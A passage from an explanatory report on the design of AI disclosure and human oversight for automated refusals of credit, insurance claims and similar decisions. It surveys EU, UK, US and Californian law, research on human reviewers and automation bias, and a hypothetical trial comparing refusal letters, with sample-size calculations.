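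Another possibility is that patients don't read what they agree to. The NYU respondents were taking a paid survey about the scribe, so they had good reason to notice that a company would be involved. Patients who receive the same information on a hospital form may not take it in. Even paid participants missed much of the information in the FCA's credit card letters. Inattention could explain much of the gap between the 45% who refused the fuller description in New York and the 1.9% who refused cameras in Florida, but it can't explain all of it, because 18% of the NYU respondents refused a short description that left out the details they liked least.

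For appeals, the better explanation is the effort involved and not knowing that an appeal is possible. In an earlier Commonwealth Fund survey, 45% of the people who had not challenged a denial did not know they could, 40% were unsure whom to contact and 23% had no time, according to TechTarget. In KFF's 2023 survey, only 40% of consumers, and 34% of those with marketplace plans, believed they had a legal right to an appeal outside the insurance company. Participants in RAND's experiment faced none of these obstacles when they said they would complain.

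Even people who had already appealed once rarely went further. When a HealthCare.gov insurer upheld its denial, customers took about 4% of the cases to an independent reviewer, although not every claim qualified. In Medicare Advantage they need not do anything, because the case goes to an independent reviewer automatically. Among the largest insurers in 2025, Medicare Advantage plans reversed 67% of appealed denials, compared with 43% for marketplace plans, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). (The 67% covers fewer insurers and only non-urgent requests, so it does not show a fall from 80.7%.)

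The US health department's inspector general has suggested that the certainty of outside review may lead Medicare Advantage insurers to consider first appeals more carefully. If so, the outside reviewer is a forum in Bovens's sense that changes how insurers behave, whether or not patients trust it or have heard of it. The two markets also differ in their patients and treatments, so outside review may be only part of the explanation.

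Having no alternative only partly explains why people don't object. It matters for an insurance denial, and perhaps for a patient already in a hospital bed, but much less for an AI scribe, which any patient can decline and still see the doctor. Many objections to scribes may be too mild to act on. A patient who would slightly prefer the doctor to type can truthfully say so in a survey, then not mention it during a ten-minute appointment about her painful knee.

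Low refusal rates therefore don't show that people trust a system, and low appeal rates are even weaker evidence. About two-thirds of Medicare beneficiaries call delays and denials by insurers a major problem, yet people in Medicare Advantage don't appeal nearly nine in ten of their denials. People with the strongest objections may not appear in the records at all, because they may avoid clinics that use AI and so never have a refusal recorded. One NYU patient wrote of doctors who use a for-profit company's AI in this way, "I would never see a doctor who uses this."

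## What the evidence implies for the design of oversight

Most people who receive a refusal never challenge it, even when the letter tells them how. A safeguard that works only when people object therefore protects only a few of them, and the rest depend on how well the organisation checks its own decisions. Disclosure laws rely on both safeguards, and several of these laws changed in 2026.

### What the law requires in December 2026

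In the European Union, the main rule already in force is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may decide automatically if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If a computer rejects a loan application on the basis of a contract or consent, the applicant can ask for a person to intervene, give her side and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender relies heavily on it.

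The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess credit or eligibility for benefits. It leaves the GDPR in place, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to defer to a machine), interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to trained staff with enough authority, and to tell people when the system makes or helps make a decision about them. Article 86 lets a person harmed by such a decision ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and of the main elements of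 the decision.

Most of this was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. It did not postpone the right to an explanation in Article 86, which applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. But that right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A bank could therefore argue that an applicant who asks for an explanation today has no right to one under the Act.

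Two other gaps will remain after the delay ends. First, the high-risk rules will cover systems already in service when they begin only if the systems' design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank that keeps its present scoring model might have no duties to its applicants under these rules. Second, the duties to notify and explain cover only listed uses such as credit, jobs and benefits. Most AI that reads scans comes under the product rules instead, so the duties largely exclude cancer scans, where accountability for mistakes was one of the British public's main concerns.

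Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required AI systems that deal directly with people, such as chatbots, to make clear that they are AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). A company could therefore no longer lawfully sell loan renewals in the EU through a chatbot that customers took for a person.

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it on 5 February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 swapped a general prohibition for a more permissive system of safeguards (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, 2026). Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions, let them respond, and let them get human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO),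 the data protection regulator, describes this as a change from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026). A bank used to need a legal ground before a computer alone could refuse an applicant, but in most cases it can now refuse her automatically and leave it to her to object.

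American lenders have had to explain credit refusals since the 1970s. Regulation B requires them to give specific, principal reasons. *Circular 2023-03* (2023), from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, states that these must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The notice must also name the lender and the federal agency that supervises it, so it identifies who is accountable and to whom. It need not mention AI or offer an appeal.

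In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew a 2022 circular on applying this duty to complex algorithms, but the duty remains because it comes from a statute and a regulation. However, since 21 July 2026, Regulation B no longer includes the "effects test" for lending practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Applicants still receive reasons, but they have one fewer ground for objecting to them.

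Since January 2025, California has required hospitals and clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information to include an AI label and instructions for reaching a human, unless a licensed clinician reads and reviews the message first. The state's privacy regulator has also written rules, which businesses must follow by 1 January 2027, for technology that replaces or largely replaces human judgement in significant decisions such as lending. Businesses must notify people beforehand. They must also let people opt out unless, for example, they offer an appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the decision. However, the underlying privacy act exempts much of the data that banks and hospitals already handle under other privacy laws.

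### What each duty takes for granted

Each of these duties protects people only under certain conditions, and the studies and records cast doubt on several of them.

| Duty | Condition for it to protect people | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI label (AI Act, California) | The label helps people judge the decision | Labels usually lower trust a little and give no information about the system's quality |
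| Reasons for the decision (Regulation B, AI Act) | People can use the reasons to find a mistake | Reasons make a refusal seem fairer, but the FCA's fuller explanations made people worse at spotting flawed logic |
| Right to challenge (GDPR, UK law) | People use it | Few people appeal insurance denials |
| Contact with a human (California) | The person who answers can help | Naming a GP for older English patients did not lead them to see the same doctor more often |
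| Human oversight (AI Act) | The reviewer catches errors | Reviewers catch some errors, depending on who they are and what they can see |

People can lose their rights under the GDPR if a token reviewer is involved, as Wilson and colleagues point out, and other laws have the same weakness. The UK's right to contest also covers only decisions without human involvement, and in California, AI-generated messages to patients need no label if a clinician has reviewed them. The UK and Californian rules on automated decisions try to solve the problem by defining human involvement. The ICO defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and California requires a reviewer who can interpret the output, analyse it with other information and change the decision.

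Organisations do not always meet such standards. The ICO contacted more than 30 employers about automated recruitment tools and found that many relied on them without effective human oversight (A&O Shearman, *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*, 2026). These employers may not have thought of their decisions as automated, in which case they would not have told rejected candidates that they could ask for a human review.

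### Whether a reviewer can do the job

Ben Green made the best-known case against relying on human reviewers in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Green surveyed 41 policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, while others stressed that officials could disagree with the algorithm or required "meaningful" human input. Green found that people could not reliably provide the oversight these policies expected. As a result, the policies made faulty algorithms look acceptable and helped agencies and vendors escape responsibility for harm.

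Green would instead put the burden on institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the justification. Banks don't have voters, but a regulator could ask them for the same evidence.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, tested whether people defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert. They asked Dutch participants to imagine sitting on a school board that had hired three teachers on trial and had to let one go. Each teacher had a written assessment from a personnel officer and a score predicting future performance. Half the participants read that an algorithm had produced the score, and the other half read that consultants had. Everyone read that the score was 95% accurate.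 The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so anyone who dismissed her was following the score over the written assessments.

| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

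About nine in ten people overrode the score, whatever its source. The civil servants followed the algorithm less often than they followed the consultants, perhaps because the survey took place weeks after the Dutch cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. Among civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap was smaller and could easily have been due to chance.

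These results are more encouraging than Green's argument, but the task was easier than real reviewing often is. The contradicting evidence was in the same table as the score, and participants had only three teachers to consider. Automation bias also includes failing to look for other evidence, and these participants did not need to look for any. A loan officer may see only a score and the data behind it, and would have to call the applicant to learn anything not in that data.

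Overriding can also introduce prejudice. In the second study, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave the lowest-scoring teacher a Moroccan surname for half of the participants. Among participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% dismissed her, compared with 8.6% when she had a typical Dutch name. The researchers had predicted this difference, which was significant in a test for a difference in that direction only (p = 0.04) but not in an ordinary two-sided test (p = 0.08). The pattern reversed among the civil servants, with 5.0% dismissing the teacher when she had the Moroccan name and 8.3% when she had the Dutch one. The researchers attribute the reversal to the scandal, which they say made officials more alert to discrimination.

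Evidence from real courts is consistent with the second study. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe research by Stevenson in Kentucky, where judges were more likely to accept a low risk score for a white defendant and to override a similar score for a Black one. To detect such a disparity, a bank would need to compare overrides across groups of applicants, not just report how often its staff departed from the score.

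In the Dutch childcare benefits system, tax employees manually checked the claims that the algorithm flagged. The country's data protection authority ruled that both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory. If the tax office had told parents that "an official checks every flagged claim", that would have been true, but some parents might have trusted the decision more and given up contesting it sooner.

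A reassuring sentence about human review can do harm by discouraging appeals. As a rough illustration, suppose an organisation wrongly refuses 1,000 people, and that, as in Medicare Advantage, about 11.5% appeal and about 80% of those win. Then 115 appeal and 92 get the decision corrected. If the sentence persuades a fifth of the 115 not to appeal, about 18 people lose what they were entitled to. Human review would make up for this only if the reviewer caught more than 18 errors before the letters went out.

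Research published since Green's survey suggests that some reviewers do better than others. In a randomised study described in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, reports that judges often override algorithms, and that in one study a subset of 62 judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. These judges seemed better at identifying what mattered in information the algorithm did not have. Human review may therefore add most where the reviewer has information the system lacks.

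### Owed to people, or justified by results

If an AI label lowers trust and few people use an appeal route, a bank might ask why it should mention either.

One answer is that the bank owes the applicant an account of its decision because it has power over her. In her doctoral thesis, *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025), Mireia Yurrita, who led the experiment on Kim's loan, connects the ability to contest AI decisions with rights to autonomy and dignity. On this view, a fall in trust doesn't justify dropping the notice, just as upsetting defendants doesn't justify withholding the charges against them. Requiring notices regardless of their effect on trust also protects people whose interests differ from the bank's. If notices were judged by that effect, an organisation could hide its use of AI whenever it expected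 to keep the secret.

But the right to be informed does not by itself determine what the notice should contain. A bank can meet its duty to inform with a paragraph that nobody understands, and long notices take time and attention from everyone who receives them.

The other answer is that disclosure is a means to an end, so organisations should keep the notices that work and drop those that don't. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026), a study of a Dutch city's public register of its algorithms, treats transparency as a step towards accountability. It quotes the scholar Albert Meijer, who says transparency helps "when there are actors capable of processing the information". Rotterdam's auditors concluded that it wasn't clear whom that city's register was meant to inform. Critics have therefore proposed writing such registers for ombudsmen,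 regulators and campaign groups, who can act on what they read.

Evaluations of disclosure can consider effects other than public trust. De Troya and colleagues cite research by Nieuwenhuizen, who found that keeping a register has a "disciplinary effect" on the organisation, because staff have to list their algorithms, identify the risks and check for safeguards. A survey of public trust would not detect this benefit, which arises even if no citizen ever opens the register.

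The weakness of the effects view is that the most important results are the hardest to measure. Nobody knows how many wrong refusals go uncorrected, so an organisation that waits for proof before disclosing anything can wait indefinitely.

The two views conflict less often than they seem to. Someone who believes that applicants have a right to reasons can still accept the FCA's finding that the fullest explanation was the worst for spotting errors, because the bank owes applicants an explanation they can use, which may not be the longest one. The views do conflict in cases like the AI scribe, where some patients say they would tell the doctor less if they knew it was recording. A doctor who cared only about complete notes might not mention the scribe. But the notice protects the patient's choice about what to reveal, so the argument from rights is stronger here.

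When a decision goes against someone, it is better to tell them what part AI played in it, the reasons for it and how to appeal, even if their trust falls. Designers can then choose the wording and order of this information by testing which version leads people to get the most mistakes corrected.

### Building the safeguard before announcing it

A person who reviews AI decisions needs power and time. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) gives four requirements for an effective overseer: the power to change what happens, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Good intentions can fail if the other conditions are missing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that overriding the system should not harm a reviewer's career, as it does when managers judge staff by how many cases they close. A bank officer who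 checks 200 scores in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. If she needs 15 minutes to read an application and call the applicant, she can manage 32 a day, and the bank must hire more officers or stop promising that someone reviews every refusal.

The bank can also test its reviewers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training them on cases that are known to be wrong, and a bank could mix such cases into the ordinary queue. If officers approve 18 of 20 planted mistakes, the bank learns that its review does not work before any applicant relies on it. European law has become less demanding on this point. The AI Omnibus replaced a duty to ensure that staff understand AI sufficiently with a duty to support the development of that understanding, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The requirement for trained overseers of high-risk systems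 does not apply until December 2027.

The bank should explain how to appeal in the refusal letter. This would help the many people who don't appeal because they don't know that they can or whom to contact. The letter should give the deadline, the documents that would help and the date by which the bank will reply, and include a form that takes minutes to complete. The bank should also tell applicants that someone else may appeal on their behalf. In her interviews with property owners, Yurrita Semperena found that people's ability to contest a decision depends on help from others, including officials and third parties.

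Some checks should happen without any action from the applicant. A bank could send every rejected appeal to an independent reviewer, as Medicare Advantage insurers must. An officer who cannot see the score could also review a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. Otherwise the bank will learn only about mistakes that somebody had the time and confidence to contest.

Deciding whom to name is harder. People want an accountable party close to them, but naming a front-line employee can make her a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for the failures of a system she has little control over. The letter could instead name a contact who handles the case and state which office controls the scoring system and is accountable for it. That office must be able to correct the data, change the model and switch it off.

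The Dutch city offers a partial model. A member of its staff commissions and manages the tool that helps caseworkers assess welfare claims. Municipal ombudsmen can investigate complaints, and the city must cooperate because the elected council, to which the ombudsmen report, has given them a supervisory mandate. Even so, the eight participants in de Troya and colleagues' study, who came from the city, the ombudsmen and campaign groups, identified hazards that the public register alone did not reveal, including that people might be unable to contest a wrong decision.

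Finally, the organisation should publish how often it changes its decisions. A single reversal rate can mislead. If a bank reverses 5% of appealed refusals, its first decisions may be excellent or its appeals staff may be rubber-stamping them. If it reverses 80%, the staff may be open-minded, the first decisions may be careless, or only applicants with the clearest cases may be appealing. The bank could also make its rate look better by discouraging strong appeals. Publishing the number of refusals, the share appealed, the share reversed and the errors in the random sample would make the figures much harder to manipulate. Unlike an AI label, these figures together would give applicants evidence of whether the bank deserves their trust.

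### Testing three refusal letters

Suppose a bank wants to know which letter to send. All three versions give the reasons that the law requires, and every sentence in them is true:

| Letter | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing |
| Reassuring | "A member of our lending team reviewed this decision" |
| Appeal | The office that controls the scoring system, a direct line, a short appeal form, a reply date and last year's appeal results |

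The bank randomly assigns each refused applicant one of the letters. It records whether each applicant appeals and whether the refusal is reversed, and asks all of them a question about trust. The staff who hear the appeals must not know which letter an applicant received, because they might treat some groups more generously.

To decide how many letters to send, the bank chooses the smallest difference that it wants to be able to detect. Suppose 2% of people who get the plain letter appeal, and the bank would care about a rise to 3%. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). The number of people needed per letter is then

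(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97] ÷ (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,800.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The term in square brackets measures how much the two appeal rates would vary by chance.

Detecting a difference in trust of d = 0.1 takes 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1², or about 1,570 answers per letter. That is fewer than the 3,800 people needed to compare appeals, but the bank knows whether each of those people appealed, whereas it learns about trust only from those who answer. Unless more than about 41% reply, the trust comparison needs more people than the appeals comparison. At the 5% response rate of the San Francisco patient survey, it would need more than 31,000 people per letter.

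Suppose the results were as follows, with trust on a scale from 1 to 7 and a standard deviation of 1.5:

| | Plain | Reassuring | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicants | 3,800 | 3,800 | 3,800 |
| Average trust | 4.00 | 4.15 | 4.00 |
| Appeals | 76 | 57 | 114 |
| Decisions reversed | 19 | 14 | 28 |

A bank that chose its letter by how much trust it produced would pick the reassuring one, which led to the fewest corrections. The appeal letter produced no more trust than the plain one, but it led to 50% more appeals. The bank reversed a quarter of the appeals in every group, so the extra appeals were about as well founded as the others. If reversals had stayed at 19, the appeal letter would mainly have encouraged people with weak cases.

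The trial is large enough to detect the difference in appeals between the plain letter and the appeal letter, but not the difference in reversals. Detecting a rise in reversals from 0.5% to 0.75% of all refused applicants would take about 15,600 people per letter, or nearly 47,000 across all three. Comparing every letter with every other also raises the risk of a false positive, and correcting for that increases the number needed to detect the difference in appeals from 3,800 to about 5,100 per letter.

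Few banks could run the larger trial quickly on their own, but a regulator could pool refusals from several. The FCA has already tested made-up credit card letters, and a trial could use the real ones that lenders send every day.
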